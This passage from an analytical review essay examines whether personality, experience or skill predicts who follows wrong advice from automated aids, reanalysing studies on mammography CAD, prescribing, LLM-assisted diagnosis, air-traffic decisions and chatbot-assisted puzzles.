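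The researchers distinguished blind compliance from blind reliance. In blind compliance, the aid raised an alarm and the student reported a threat without looking, which leads to a commission error when the alarm is false. In blind reliance, the aid raised no alarm and the student neither looked nor reported a threat, which leads to an omission error when the aid has missed one. Before the session, the students had filled in questionnaires covering 28 aspects of their personality, attitudes and decision-making.

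None of these 28 measures was related to compliance, but four were related to blind reliance. Students who took more risks, put off decisions or depended more on others' advice were less likely to rely on the aid's silence. The fourth measure was rational decision-making, but Hidalgo and colleagues call that relationship positive while reporting a negative coefficient, so its direction is unclear. The coefficients are slopes, so their size depends on each questionnaire's units, but the reported significance levels imply correlations of roughly 0.3 in size.

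Chance could easily account for four such results. If the researchers compared all 28 measures with the five kinds of behaviour they recorded, they made 140 comparisons, and about seven would have been significant even if personality had no effect. They also removed outliers before the analysis. Some of the results are the opposite of what one would expect. For example, people who take more risks checked a silent aid more often.

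Hidalgo and colleagues report an association between agreeableness and the students' detection scores, but it missed the usual threshold for significance. Detection scores reflect how quickly and accurately the students found threats, not how much they depended on the aid. Their abstract nevertheless lists agreeableness among the characteristics associated with dependence on the aid.

The lack of any link with compliance is the most relevant result for commission errors, but it isn't strong evidence that personality is irrelevant. With 52 people, the experiment had an 80 percent chance of detecting a correlation of about 0.38, but it could easily have missed one of 0.2. Blind compliance also includes accepting correct alarms without looking, so it doesn't measure only susceptibility to wrong advice.

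### What a correlation of 0.2 would do for hiring

Suppose a questionnaire did correlate at 0.2 with the tendency to follow wrong advice. An employer gives it to 1,000 applicants, 200 of whom would follow a particular wrong recommendation, and rejects the 200 with the highest scores.

The usual way to calculate the result is with a bivariate normal model, which assumes that scores and the tendency to follow both have bell-shaped distributions. The 20 percent of people with the strongest tendency count as followers. The table gives the results for several correlations.

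| Correlation with the tendency to follow | Followers among the 200 rejected | Followers among the 800 hired | Share of those hired who follow |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40 | 160 | 20% |
| 0.2 | 57 | 143 | 18% |
| 0.4 | 76 | 124 | 16% |
| 0.6 | 99 | 101 | 13% |

With a correlation of 0.2, about 28 percent of the rejected applicants would have followed the wrong recommendation, compared with 20 percent of all applicants. The employer would have rejected 143 people who would not have followed it and hired 143 who would have. Screening would reduce the share of followers only from 20 percent of applicants to 18 percent of those hired. Even if the employer rejected half of all applicants, the share among those hired would be between 15 and 16 percent.

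(If 0.2 is the correlation with the yes-or-no outcome instead of the tendency behind it, about 32 percent of the top-scoring fifth would be followers. The share among those hired would then be about 17 percent.)

Training looks more promising than selecting operators with a test. In the second of the 2012 experiments, one early failure reduced the share of followers to about 5 percent. In the model above, even a test with a correlation of 0.6 would reduce it only to 13 percent. The true effect of training could be smaller than in that experiment, but the employer would not have to reject anybody.

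A weak correlation with a single error doesn't always mean that the test is poor, because luck plays a part too. For a perfect measure of each person's probability of following, the correlation with a single yes-or-no outcome would be

σ / √(p(1 − p))

where σ is the standard deviation of people's probabilities and p is their average. In the mixed group of operators described at the start, σ is about 0.16 and p is 0.2, so the highest possible correlation is about 0.41. A questionnaire that correlated at 0.5 with people's true probabilities would correlate at only about 0.2 with whether they followed one wrong recommendation.

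If everyone received five independent wrong recommendations, the highest possible correlation between a test and the number they followed would rise to about 0.71. With 40, as in the genetic study, it would be about 0.94. Researchers therefore need many wrong recommendations per person to find out whether a test works. A fairly good test could look almost useless in an AutoCAMS experiment with one wrong diagnosis.

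A test that predicts how many errors an operator will make in a year could be worth using in jobs where operators get wrong advice every week and each error does little harm. The same test would help an employer much less if the main danger is a single rare failure.

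## Clinicians given wrong advice

Hospitals already know how long their clinicians have practised and what qualifications they hold, so they could use either to predict who follows wrong advice without a new test. Clinical studies also often have each person judge dozens of cases, several with wrong advice. But it is harder to tell whether the advice caused an error. In AutoCAMS, nearly every student without an aid got the critical fault right, so most of the errors with the aid must have come from its advice. Clinical cases are hard, and a radiologist who misses a cancer that the computer also missed might have missed it anyway. To find out, researchers need to know how often similar clinicians miss the same cancer without the computer.

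### Cancers the computer did not mark

Computer-aided detection (CAD) marks areas of a mammogram, an X-ray image of the breast, that might be cancerous. A clinician then decides whether to recall the woman for further tests. The designers meant the marks only to draw attention to areas the clinician might overlook, so a missing mark isn't supposed to mean that the breast is healthy. A clinician who misses a cancer because the tool didn't mark it makes an omission error, not a commission error.

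In *Effects of incorrect computer-aided detection (CAD) output on human decision-making in mammography*, Alberdi, Povyakalo and colleagues (2004) showed 20 British readers the mammograms of 60 women, half of whom had cancer. They chose the cases so that the CAD tool had missed 20 of the 30 cancers, with no marks on 9 of those images and marks only in the wrong places on the other 11. All the readers had used the tool in an earlier trial, where it missed far fewer cancers, and the researchers didn't warn them of the change.

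The readers recalled only 52 percent of the women with cancer. The computer's advice might have misled them, or the cancers might have been hard to see. To find out which, the researchers showed the same images to 19 other readers without the tool.

| Women | Recalled with CAD | Recalled without it |
|---|---|---|
| 10 with a correctly marked cancer | 81% | 90% |
| 11 with marks only in the wrong places | 53% | 66% |
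| 9 with cancer and no marks | 21% | 46% |
| 12 without cancer, but with marks | 8% | 13% |
| 18 without cancer or marks | 6% | 12% |

Cancers that the software misses also tend to be hard for people. Readers with CAD did 60 percentage points worse on unmarked cancers than on marked ones (21 versus 81 percent), but readers without CAD also did 44 points worse on the same unmarked cancers. The missing marks therefore seem to explain only part of the 60-point gap.

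The readers with CAD also recalled fewer women in every row, even when the tool had marked the cancer correctly. The researchers added the second study later, so they couldn't assign readers to the groups at random. The first group had twelve radiologists and the second had six, and the groups may have differed in how readily they recalled women, regardless of CAD.

Odds give a fairer comparison between the rows, since percentages close to 0 or 100 have little room to change. In four of the five rows, the odds of recall with CAD were between 0.47 and 0.58 times the odds without it. For unmarked cancers, the ratio was 0.31. If the average of the other four ratios had applied there too, readers with CAD would have recalled about 31 percent of the women with unmarked cancers. So about 15 of the 25 points lost may reflect a general reluctance to recall, and only about 10 may reflect the missing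 marks. Using CAD could have caused the reluctance, but this comparison can't show whether it did.

A recall also counted as correct even if something other than the cancer had prompted it. Six senior readers reviewed the cancers, and from their comments the researchers judged that six of the cancers were probably invisible on a mammogram. Judging from the published averages, readers without CAD recalled nearly half of those six women, presumably because something else looked suspicious, while readers with CAD recalled about one in six. Among the remaining women with unmarked cancers, readers recalled 54 percent without CAD and 33 percent with it.

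Patient Care's *Mammograms Meaning Radiologists Reign Over Computer* reported a study that found a smaller loss. Among cancers diagnosed within a year, radiologists detected 37.4 percent of those CAD didn't mark when they read without it, and 30.1 percent when they read with it. They detected about 83 percent of the cancers CAD did mark either way, so a general reluctance to recall patients can't explain the loss.

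Alberdi, Strigini and colleagues (2009), in *Why Are People's Decisions Sometimes Worse with Computer Support?*, argue that complacency is too simple an explanation for such errors. A reader may stop searching too soon, or may reverse a decision to recall a patient after seeing that the tool marked nothing. Readers who know the tool is there may also want stronger signs of cancer before they recall anyone. Even readers who distrust the tool can miss more cancers, because explaining away its false marks leaves them less time for the rest of the image.

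Eye tracking gives some support to the idea that people search less. According to AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography*, readers' median detection rate fell from 71 to 39 percent when an AI wrongly gave no warning. They also looked at the cancers less often and for less time. But some might have seen the suspicious area and quickly dismissed it, which would also shorten their gaze.

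The readers with CAD in the 2004 study often missed the same cancers. One woman with an unmarked cancer was recalled by 16 of the 20 readers, but seven others were each recalled by two or fewer. Almost all the readers made the same error on those seven cases, so a susceptible minority is unlikely to explain these errors.

With CAD, individual readers detected between 27 and 70 percent of the 30 cancers. A range that wide among 20 people implies a standard deviation of about 11 or 12 percentage points, compared with at most 9 from chance, so the readers probably differed in how well they detected cancer. Identifying the readers CAD harmed most would have required the same people to read the images both with and without it.

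### Do the marks hinder the best readers?

In the earlier trial, 50 readers each judged 180 cases, including 60 cancers, once with CAD and once without, at least a week apart and in random order. On average, CAD made no significant difference. Povyakalo, Alberdi and colleagues reanalysed the data in *How to Discriminate between Computer-Aided and Computer-Hindered Decisions* (2013) to see whether CAD had helped some readers and hindered others.

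They measured each reader's skill without CAD as

s = sensitivity + specificity − 1

where sensitivity is the share of women with cancer whom the reader recalls, and specificity is the share of women without cancer whom the reader doesn't recall. A reader who recalls people at random scores 0 and a perfect reader scores 1. The 50 readers scored between 0.37 and 0.76. The difficulty of a cancer, d, was the share of readers who had missed it without CAD.

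Povyakalo and colleagues then used logistic regression to estimate the probability that a reader of skill s would recall a woman whose cancer had difficulty d. They did this separately for the readings with and without CAD, and took the difference as the effect of the tool:

effect(d, s) = p_with(d, s) − p_without(d, s)

To check the pattern against the raw data, they split the readers at a skill of 0.65 and the cancers at a difficulty of 0.5. With CAD, the 44 less skilled readers recalled 1.6 percentage points more of the women with the 45 easier cancers (95 percent confidence interval 0.3 to 2.8), which is less than one extra cancer per reader. The six most skilled readers recalled 14.5 points fewer of the women with the 15 difficult cancers (3.4 to 25.7), or about two fewer cancers per reader.

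If this is right, CAD harms the performance of the most skilled readers most, but much of their loss could come from regression to the mean. The six readers were classed as the most skilled because they had done best without CAD, and the analysis used those same readings as their baseline. People at the top of a ranking have usually had some luck, so their scores would tend to fall on a second reading even without CAD.

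Without CAD, the six readers had recalled 40 percent of the women with difficult cancers, compared with 29 percent for the other 44. If that advantage was entirely luck, they would have lost about 11 points on a second reading even with no effect from the tool. Their observed loss of 14.5 points is not much larger, given the uncertainty in that estimate.

Povyakalo and colleagues thought this explanation unlikely because readers' skill scores did not correlate significantly with their sensitivity. But the p-value was 0.08, so this is weak evidence against it. A better check would be to rank the readers on half the cases and measure the effect of CAD on the other half.

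They also chose both cut-offs after seeing where the effect changed direction, and they describe the analysis as exploratory. The pattern also doesn't look much like following wrong output. When they repeated the check on incorrectly marked cancers alone, they found no significant effect. The largest loss in the regression, 43 points, was for cancers that the tool had marked correctly, which a reader who followed the marks would have found. This estimate is for a skill score of 0.758, which only the best reader reached.

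### What would the clinician have decided alone?

Comparing the same clinician's decisions with and without advice does not fully isolate the effect of the advice, because experts often judge the same image differently on another day. In the trial with 50 readers, Alberdi and colleagues found that about 28 percent of recall decisions differed between a reader's two sessions. Some of these decisions would have changed even without CAD.

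Suppose clinicians judge 100 cases correctly on their own, then see the same cases again with wrong advice and get 25 wrong. If they would have got 15 wrong on a second look without advice, the advice caused only about 10 of the errors. Researchers therefore need to include a group that judges the cases twice without advice, or compare errors in both directions, as Povyakalo and colleagues did.

Asking for a decision immediately before and after the advice removes most of this inconsistency. Kate Goddard, Abdul Roudsari and Jeremy Wyatt used this design in a prescribing experiment published in 2014, giving 26 British general practitioners 20 hypothetical cases. For each, the doctors chose a prescription, saw simulated computer advice and could then change their minds. The advice was wrong in six cases.

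Overall, the advice raised the share of correct prescriptions from about 50 to 58 percent. But in 5.2 percent of all cases, or about 27 of 520, a doctor replaced a correct prescription with a wrong one. If nearly all of these changes followed wrong advice, they happened in about 17 percent of the 156 cases where the advice was wrong. In many of those 156 cases, though, the doctor's first prescription was already wrong. If the six scenarios with wrong advice were about as hard as the rest, doctors who started with a correct prescription dropped it after wrong advice roughly a third of the time.

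Doctors with less clinical experience changed their prescriptions more often. That doesn't necessarily mean wrong advice misled them more, because most of the changes that affected accuracy improved it, and doctors who know less have more to gain from advice.

This design may make people harder to mislead, because they commit to an answer first. Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient* describes an experiment in which physicians deferred more to an AI when they saw its suggestion before forming their own judgement. In a clinic where the advice appears with the patient's record, doctors may follow it more often than Goddard's did.

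### Radiologists with more and less experience

Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, in *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), tested whether experience protects radiologists from wrong advice. The 27 radiologists sorted mammograms into BI-RADS categories, a standard scale for how suspicious an image looks. The radiologists saw suggestions they believed came from a new AI system. According to *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, the first ten suggestions were correct, to make the system seem credible, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

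| Experience | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

On average, inexperienced radiologists got nearly ten of the 12 wrong, and very experienced ones got six or seven wrong. Errors this common can't come from a small minority of radiologists. According to Physician's Weekly (2023), inexperienced radiologists were also significantly more likely than the others to follow the AI when it suggested too high a category.

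These figures compare wrong suggestions with right ones, so they don't show how the radiologists would have done alone. If an inexperienced radiologist would read 60 percent of the mammograms correctly without help, then right suggestions added about 20 points and wrong ones took away about 40. The 60-point gap between the columns is the sum of the benefit and the harm.

The missing baseline also makes the effect of experience hard to interpret. All three groups scored about 80 percent when the suggestions were right, so the suggestions may have hidden differences in skill. Very experienced radiologists may have resisted wrong suggestions better, or they may just have known more of the answers.

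A larger study casts doubt on experience as a predictor. In *Heterogeneity and predictors of the effects of AI assistance on radiologists* (2024), Feiyang Yu and colleagues analysed how 140 radiologists read chest X-rays with and without AI. The AI improved some radiologists' performance and worsened that of others, but years of experience, subspecialty and familiarity with AI tools did not reliably predict who would benefit. Weaker radiologists did not consistently benefit more. Radiologists performed worse when the AI's predictions were inaccurate.

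The two results are compatible. Yu's team measured how much the AI changed each radiologist's performance, which accounts for their initial skill. Dratsch's figures are for final accuracy, which depends on both skill and resistance to the AI. Experienced radiologists may therefore make fewer errors than others when the advice is wrong, even if it reduces their accuracy just as much.

### Nurses and physicians assessing wounds

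Kücking, Hübner and colleagues, in *Automation Bias in AI-Decision Support* (2024), studied 133 nurses and 77 physicians in Germany, who judged from images whether the edges of chronic wounds showed maceration, which is damage from too much moisture. They judged six images alone and then six with an AI's recommendation, which was wrong for three. The researchers didn't tell them that the AI could be wrong.

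On average, participants agreed with about 39 percent of the wrong recommendations, counting "not sure" as half an agreement. The researchers estimated how each characteristic related to this rate, holding the others constant.

| Characteristic | Difference in agreement with wrong recommendations, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| All six unaided images right, compared with none | −24.7 |
| Certified training in wound care | −12.5 |
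| Physician, compared with nurse | −9.1 |
| Woman, compared with man | −7.9 |
| Each extra point for the AI's perceived benefit, on a 7-point scale | +2.5 |
| Age | No effect |

Together these differences are large. The model predicts that a male nurse without the training who got half of the unaided images right and gave the AI the highest rating would agree with about 65 percent of the wrong recommendations. It predicts about 8 percent for a female physician with the training who got all of the unaided images right and gave the AI the lowest rating. But all six characteristics together explain only 24 percent of the variance between people.

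Before the adjustment, physicians agreed with 37.5 percent of the wrong recommendations and nurses with 39.4 percent. The nine-point difference appears only after the adjustment, probably because more of the nurses had trained in wound care. A hospital would gain very little by trusting its physicians more than its nurses on this task. The certificate would be a better guide, since people who had it agreed with 29 percent of the wrong recommendations and people without it agreed with 46 percent.

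The rating of the AI's benefit is a less useful predictor because participants gave it at the end, so it may reflect how often they had just agreed with the AI. Skitka's students also completed their questionnaires at the end.

It's also unclear how much of the agreement came from following the AI. The question had two possible answers, so anyone who got it wrong would agree with the wrong recommendation even if they had ignored it. A group that ignored the AI and was right 61 percent of the time would produce the same 39 percent agreement. Kücking and colleagues say they needed no control group because everyone had judged six images unaided. But they used those scores only to predict who would agree, and they don't report the average score.

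Participants with more diagnostic skill or a wound-care certificate would have agreed with fewer wrong recommendations even if the AI had influenced nobody, so neither skill nor the certificate identifies people who are resistant to automation bias. Skill still matters to a hospital, because a wrong decision harms patients whatever caused it.

The spread between participants isn't evidence of a distinct group of followers either. Their agreement rates had a standard deviation of about 24 percentage points, whereas chance alone would have produced about 28 points if everyone had been equally likely to agree with every wrong recommendation. Giving half-points for uncertain answers reduced the observed spread, as did any differences in difficulty between the images. Participants did differ, since their characteristics predicted some of the variation, but each saw only three wrong recommendations,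 which is too few to show much more.

Another study, of 223 health professionals in a simulated diagnostic task, did compare wrong advice with a baseline. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of AI in medical education, reports that they became significantly less accurate than at baseline when the AI was wrong. The review also states that correct advice made an accurate decision ten times as probable. That figure must refer to the odds, because a probability above 10% cannot increase tenfold.

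### Physicians advised by language models

Language models can explain a diagnosis in fluent prose, which may make a wrong one more convincing. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial from the summer of 2025 with 44 physicians in Pakistan. All had completed 20 hours of AI training, which included how to evaluate a model's output critically. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. For half of the physicians, the researchers deliberately put errors into three of the six recommendations.

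| Average result | Recommendations without errors | Errors in three of six |
|---|---|---|
| Score for diagnostic reasoning | 84.9% | 73.3% |
| First-choice diagnosis correct | 90.5% | 76.1% |

The second column includes the three cases where the advice was sound. If the physicians did equally well on those, the whole 14.4-point loss in first-choice diagnoses came from the other three cases, where the share of correct diagnoses must have fallen by about 29 points, from 90.5 to about 62 percent.

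According to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*, about 70 percent of participants in both groups consulted ChatGPT. If the errors affected only those who consulted it, their accuracy on the three cases fell by about 41 points. The average doesn't show whether the same physicians were misled each time.

The trial measures the effect of replacing correct advice with wrong advice, which is the right comparison for someone deciding how much to spend on making a model more accurate. It can't show how many of the errors came from following the wrong advice, because some physicians in the control group may have needed the correct advice to reach the right diagnosis. A third group with no advice would separate the errors that wrong advice caused from those that correct advice prevented.

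A follow-up trial, *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, tested a way to reduce the harm from wrong advice. In it, 72 physicians with AI training diagnosed six cases with optional advice from ChatGPT-5.1, which again contained deliberate errors in three. Half of the physicians also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark and a traffic-light signal for each recommendation, based on ratings by three other language models. They scored 7.6 percentage points higher than the other physicians (95 percent confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

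The researchers call this a behavioural nudge, but the traffic light also gave the physicians new information. Some may have checked a doubtful recommendation more carefully, as the researchers intended. Others may have followed the traffic light instead of ChatGPT, which would leave them just as vulnerable to error when the light was wrong. Veeva's *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, a copy of the trial's registration, lists experience, gender and earlier use of language models as factors that might change how well the nudge works. A nudge could work equally well for everyone even if some physicians follow wrong advice much more than others.

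Physicians may also be slow to learn from the outcomes of their decisions that an AI is wrong. In *Doctors vs. Algorithms* (Vinas, Blanco and Matute, 2026), an AI wrongly classified fictitious patients as either highly or barely sensitive to a treatment. Physicians treated a series of these patients and saw the results, which were enough to show that all the patients were equally sensitive. According to the paper's subtitle, physicians "struggle to learn from evidence that contradicts AI suggestions". In AutoCAMS, by contrast, a failed repair exposed a wrong diagnosis within a minute. When a treatment works for some patients and not for others, one bad outcome is weak evidence, so a physician has to compare many patients to notice that the AI's classification is useless.

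## Experiments in which each person meets many wrong recommendations

The AutoCAMS experiments usually scored one wrong diagnosis per person, and most of the clinical studies used a dozen wrong recommendations or fewer. An air-traffic experiment used 120. If a person meets only one wrong recommendation, their measured rate of following wrong advice must be either 0 or 100 percent. Over 120 recommendations, the measured rate varies by chance with a standard deviation of about four percentage points, so someone who follows 15 percent of wrong advice would stand out clearly from someone who follows 40 percent.

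### Two aircraft and eight seconds

In *Inhibitory cognitive control allows automated advice to improve accuracy while minimizing misuse*, Strickland, Heathcote and colleagues (2021) tested 24 students and members of the public in Western Australia. On each trial, two aircraft flew towards the same point, and the participant had eight seconds to decide whether they would come too close. Each participant made 2,400 of these decisions over two days, half with an aid that displayed "conflict" or "non-conflict" beside each aircraft. The aid was wrong once in every ten trials.

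The experiment gave people good reasons not to lean on the aid. The program told them about every error as soon as they made it. Accepting a wrong recommendation also cost nine times as much as any other mistake, so a participant who accepted every recommendation would have earned no bonus for those trials. (They knew that this error was especially expensive, but not by how much.)

| Trials | Correct decisions | Average time for a correct decision |
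|---|---|---|
| Aid right | 94% | 2.08 seconds |
| Matching trials without the aid | 89% | 2.03 seconds |
| Aid wrong | 73% | 2.48 seconds |
| Matching trials without the aid | 89% | 2.02 seconds |

Participants followed wrong advice 27 percent of the time. They made the same mistake on about 11 percent of the matching trials without the aid, so the advice accounts for about 16 of the 27 percentage points. Across all trials, the aid still raised correct decisions slightly, from 89 to about 92 percent.

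### Advice that holds back the other answer

Strickland and colleagues explain these results with a model in which evidence for "conflict" and "non-conflict" builds up separately, at rates that vary from trial to trial. The person gives the answer whose evidence reaches its threshold first.

Advice could affect the race by speeding up the recommended answer, which the researchers call excitation, or by slowing down the opposite answer, which they call inhibition. Strong excitation would be dangerous because the advice could push an answer over the threshold before the person had taken in anything about the aircraft. With inhibition, the recommended answer still needs evidence from the display to reach the threshold.

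When the researchers fitted the model to the data, they found strong inhibition and only slight excitation. The response times also support this result. Correct advice didn't make people faster, even though excitation should have, but wrong advice delayed their correct answers by almost half a second.

A simplified version shows how this produces errors. Suppose a person gives an answer once the evidence for it reaches one unit, and evidence builds up at an average of 0.5 units a second for the right answer and 0.3 for the wrong one. The right answer then takes about two seconds, or two and a half if wrong advice slows its rate to 0.4 units a second. If each rate varies across trials with a standard deviation of 0.12, the wrong answer would come first on 12 percent of trials without advice and 28 percent with wrong advice.

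These rates are invented to resemble the real results, but they show that a group can follow a good deal of wrong advice even if nobody in it is especially susceptible. Everyone in the example is identical and weighs the evidence from the aircraft, yet each person still follows more than a quarter of the wrong advice, on the trials where the evidence happens to build up slowly.

### How far apart were the 24?

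The article gives averages, not each person's rate. Its standard errors can't show how much people differed, because Strickland and colleagues calculated them with a method that suits comparing conditions but first removes the differences between people.

One of their exploratory results does set a minimum for it. The people who gained most accuracy from correct advice also lost most from wrong advice, with a correlation of 0.79. The gains and losses come from separate trials, so luck on individual trials can't make them rise and fall together. For a correlation that high, at least 62 percent (0.79²) of the variance in people's losses has to reflect real differences. Luck gives each measured loss a standard deviation of about 5 points, which puts the standard deviation of the real differences at about 6 points or more, around the average loss of 16. (With only 24 people the true correlation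 could be as low as 0.57, and the minimum would then be about 3 points.)

If the real spread is close to 6 points, wrong advice hurt nearly everyone's performance, and nobody differed greatly from the rest. A much larger spread could include some people who ignored the aid and others who usually obeyed it. Strickland and colleagues have made their data public, so anyone could check the spread. Each day included 60 wrong recommendations, enough to see whether wrong advice hurt the same people most on both days. The article reports only that the average effects were smaller on the second day.

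The correlation also suggests that some people gave the aid more weight than others did, whether or not it was right. Differences in skill could produce the same pattern, though, because someone who finds the task hard has more to gain from correct advice and less evidence of their own against wrong advice.

Strickland and colleagues suggest that employers might select or train people for their ability to inhibit responses. That would need testing first, because in simulations from their model, inhibition caused most of the harm from wrong advice and most of the benefit from correct advice. Participants' trust in the aid, rated at the end, was not significantly associated with what they gained or lost. With 24 people, the experiment could easily have missed a correlation below about 0.55.

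### Tutors and people recruited online

*AI Knows Best?* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2025) compared 47 trained tutors with 48 people recruited through the website Prolific. Both groups judged whether a tutor had praised a student effectively, which means acknowledging what the student did instead of just saying "good job". Each person judged 20 examples without AI and 20 with each of four AI displays. One showed only the AI's verdict, and the others added a written explanation, highlighted words or both. The AI was wrong on four of every 20 examples, so each person saw 16 wrong verdicts.

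When shown only the verdicts, tutors agreed with 66.0 percent of the wrong verdicts and online participants with 75.5 percent. Many would have given the same wrong answers without seeing the verdicts.

| Share of answers that were wrong | Tutors | Online participants |
|---|---|---|
| AI wrong, verdict hidden | 51.6% | 53.6% |
| AI wrong, verdict shown | 66.0% | 75.5% |
| AI right, verdict hidden | 25% | 22% |
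| AI right, verdict shown | 21% | 13% |

(The last two rows follow from the overall accuracy that Chen and colleagues report.)

The tutors moved less towards the AI's answer than the online participants did, whether it was right or wrong. They seem to have given the AI less weight in general, with no sign that they were better at telling its right answers from its wrong ones. As a result, they were slightly less accurate overall, at 70 percent against 74. The groups also differed in age, with the tutors averaging 22 and the online participants 39, so expertise may not be the reason.

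Four wrong verdicts per display are too few to identify people who always follow the advice, because if every online participant had the same 75.5 percent chance of agreeing with each one, about a third would still agree with all four. But the published standard deviations show whether people were consistent from one display to the next. If a person's error rates under the five conditions were unrelated, the standard deviation of people's average error rates would be about 11 points for the tutors and 10 for the online participants. The actual figures were 16.5 and 11.4.

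This implies an average correlation between any two conditions of about 0.33 for tutors and 0.09 for online participants. The online participants agreed with the AI more often, but they show little sign of including a distinct set of followers. The tutors differed from one another more consistently throughout the session. The estimate for online participants is imprecise because, with only four examples per condition, chance can greatly affect the results.

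The tutors' consistency may have little to do with AI. One of the five conditions showed no verdict, and in three of its four errors in each set, the AI called good praise bad. A tutor with strict standards would make the same three mistakes whatever the screen displayed. Data on how much each tutor's answers changed when the verdict appeared would settle this, but Chen and colleagues give only the error rates.

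### A chatbot that people could choose to open

Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, let participants choose whether to see the advice, whereas most experiments show it to them regardless. Their three experiments, with a total of 1,372 people, used seven puzzles from the Cognitive Reflection Test, in which the answer that first comes to mind is wrong. In the best-known puzzle of this kind, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. Most people first think the ball costs ten cents, but it costs five.

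A chatbot built on GPT-4o was available beside each puzzle. Hidden instructions made it give the right answer to some puzzles and the tempting wrong answer to others, each time with a short explanation. Shaw and Nave define "cognitive surrender" as adopting an AI's answer with minimal scrutiny. They count it whenever someone opens the chatbot, receives a wrong answer and submits it. This measure is broader than their definition because it includes people who thought the explanation through and found it convincing.

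In the first experiment, people opened the chatbot on slightly more than half of the puzzles. When they opened it, they followed 92.7 percent of its right answers and 79.8 percent of its wrong ones. Across all the puzzles, including those where they didn't open the chatbot, they got 71.0 percent right when it was set to be right and 31.5 percent right when it was set to be wrong. A separate group without a chatbot got 45.8 percent right.

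In the third experiment, one group received 20 cents and a lottery ticket for each correct answer, and learned after each puzzle whether they had been right. They followed 58 percent of the wrong recommendations, compared with 80 percent in the group without payment or feedback. They also followed slightly more of the right ones, so they had become better at telling the two apart, not just more suspicious. Because the same people received both payment and feedback, the experiment can't show which one helped.

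These experiments can't measure how often each person follows wrong advice, because the average participant opened the chatbot on fewer than two of the puzzles where it was wrong. They do show how unevenly people consulted it. In the second experiment, 485 participants each had the chatbot available on six puzzles, and they opened it 52 percent of the time. 170 of them (35 percent) opened it once or never, compared with the 9 percent or so expected if everyone had been equally likely to open it.

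Shaw and Nave call these people "Independents" and the other 315 "AI-Users". They set the dividing line before the experiment, so the labels alone don't show that two natural groups exist. The numbers are slight evidence that they do, because if participants had been spread evenly from never opening the chatbot to opening it all six times, only 29 percent would have fallen below the line. The article doesn't report how many people opened it on none of the puzzles or on all of them, which would show whether few participants fell in between.

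Most participants relied on the chatbot, though. The 315 AI-Users must have opened it between 4.3 and 4.8 times each on average, and they accounted for at least 89 percent of all openings. Without time pressure, they got 80 percent of the puzzles right when the chatbot was right and 20 percent when it was wrong. The group that stands out in this experiment is the large minority who hardly used the AI and so had little chance of being misled by it.

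### Why the rates run from 20 to 80 percent

In *Beyond AI advice*, Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026) found that people followed wrong advice much less often. They reanalysed ten datasets in which 1,229 people made about 41,800 judgements on subjects from skin cancer and colonoscopy to deepfakes and fake hotel reviews. When a person's own judgement was right and the AI's advice was wrong, the person kept their answer 80 percent of the time.

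That figure covers only people who had the right answer before the advice. Shaw and Nave's 79.8 percent also includes people who would have given the tempting wrong answer without advice. Where a study reports how often people were wrong without advice, we can make the figures roughly comparable by calculating what share of the right answers were lost because of the wrong advice.

| Participants | Wrong without advice | Wrong with wrong advice | Right answers lost |
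|---|---|---|---|
| Strickland and colleagues | 11% | 27% | 18% |
| Chen and colleagues, tutors | 51.6% | 66.0% | 30% |
| Chen and colleagues, online participants | 53.6% | 75.5% | 47% |
| Shaw and Nave, all puzzles with a chatbot | 54.2% | 68.5% | 31% |
| Shaw and Nave, puzzles where people opened it | 54.2% | At least 79.8% | At least 56% |

(The last column assumes that wrong advice never turned a wrong answer into a right one. The bottom row also assumes that people who opened the chatbot would have done as well alone as everyone else.)

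Berger's 20 percent is close to the result of the aircraft task and well below the others. One likely reason is that people tend to defend an answer they have already given, as the clinical experiments suggested. The puzzles and the praise examples were also hard enough that many people who were right may have been unsure of their answers.

Berger and colleagues also show how often people agree with a wrong AI without seeing its advice. They simulated a procedure in which a person and an AI judge a case separately and a second person decides if they disagree. Neither person sees the AI's answer. When the first person was right and the AI was wrong, the second person agreed with the AI in 53 percent of cases. As with the mammograms, the AI tends to err on cases that also mislead people.

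How an interface presents advice also changes how often people follow it. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, 240 participants judged used-car prices with an AI that combined photographs and specifications. People followed the AI's advice more when the display showed that its readings of the two agreed, although the advice was right 75 percent of the time whether or not the readings agreed. Seeing the separate readings made the advice more persuasive but did not help people tell when it was wrong.

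### Following less without judging better

The tutors followed less wrong advice because they followed less advice of any kind. Berger and colleagues separate this general reluctance from the ability to tell good advice from bad, using signal detection theory. Let H be the share of correct advice that a person accepts after first disagreeing with it, and F the share of wrong advice. With z as the function that converts a proportion into a position on the normal curve,

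d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½ [z(H) + z(F)]

where d′ measures how well the person tells correct from wrong advice, and c measures reluctance to accept advice at all.

Suppose that Anna accepts 60 percent of the correct advice she first disagreed with and 40 percent of the wrong advice, while Ben accepts 30 and 15 percent. Ben follows less than half as much wrong advice, but both have a d′ of about 0.51. A test that counted only commission errors would rate Ben as the safer operator, even though he is no better at telling wrong advice from correct advice and rejects far more of the correct advice.

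Across the ten datasets, people accepted 34 percent of correct advice that contradicted them and 20 percent of wrong advice. These rates give a sensitivity (d′) of about 0.43 and a response criterion (c) of about 0.63, so the average participant tended to reject advice and was not very good at telling correct advice from wrong.

Berger and colleagues divided people into high, middle and low performers by their unaided accuracy in the five datasets where the same people judged the same cases with and without advice. They found no systematic difference between the high and low performers on either measure. High performers still made fewer errors with advice, because they started with more right answers. The lack of a systematic difference fits the study of 140 radiologists, in which experience did not reliably predict who benefited from AI, but it doesn't rule out large differences between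 people within each performance group.

### Reasoning ability, enjoyment of thinking and trust

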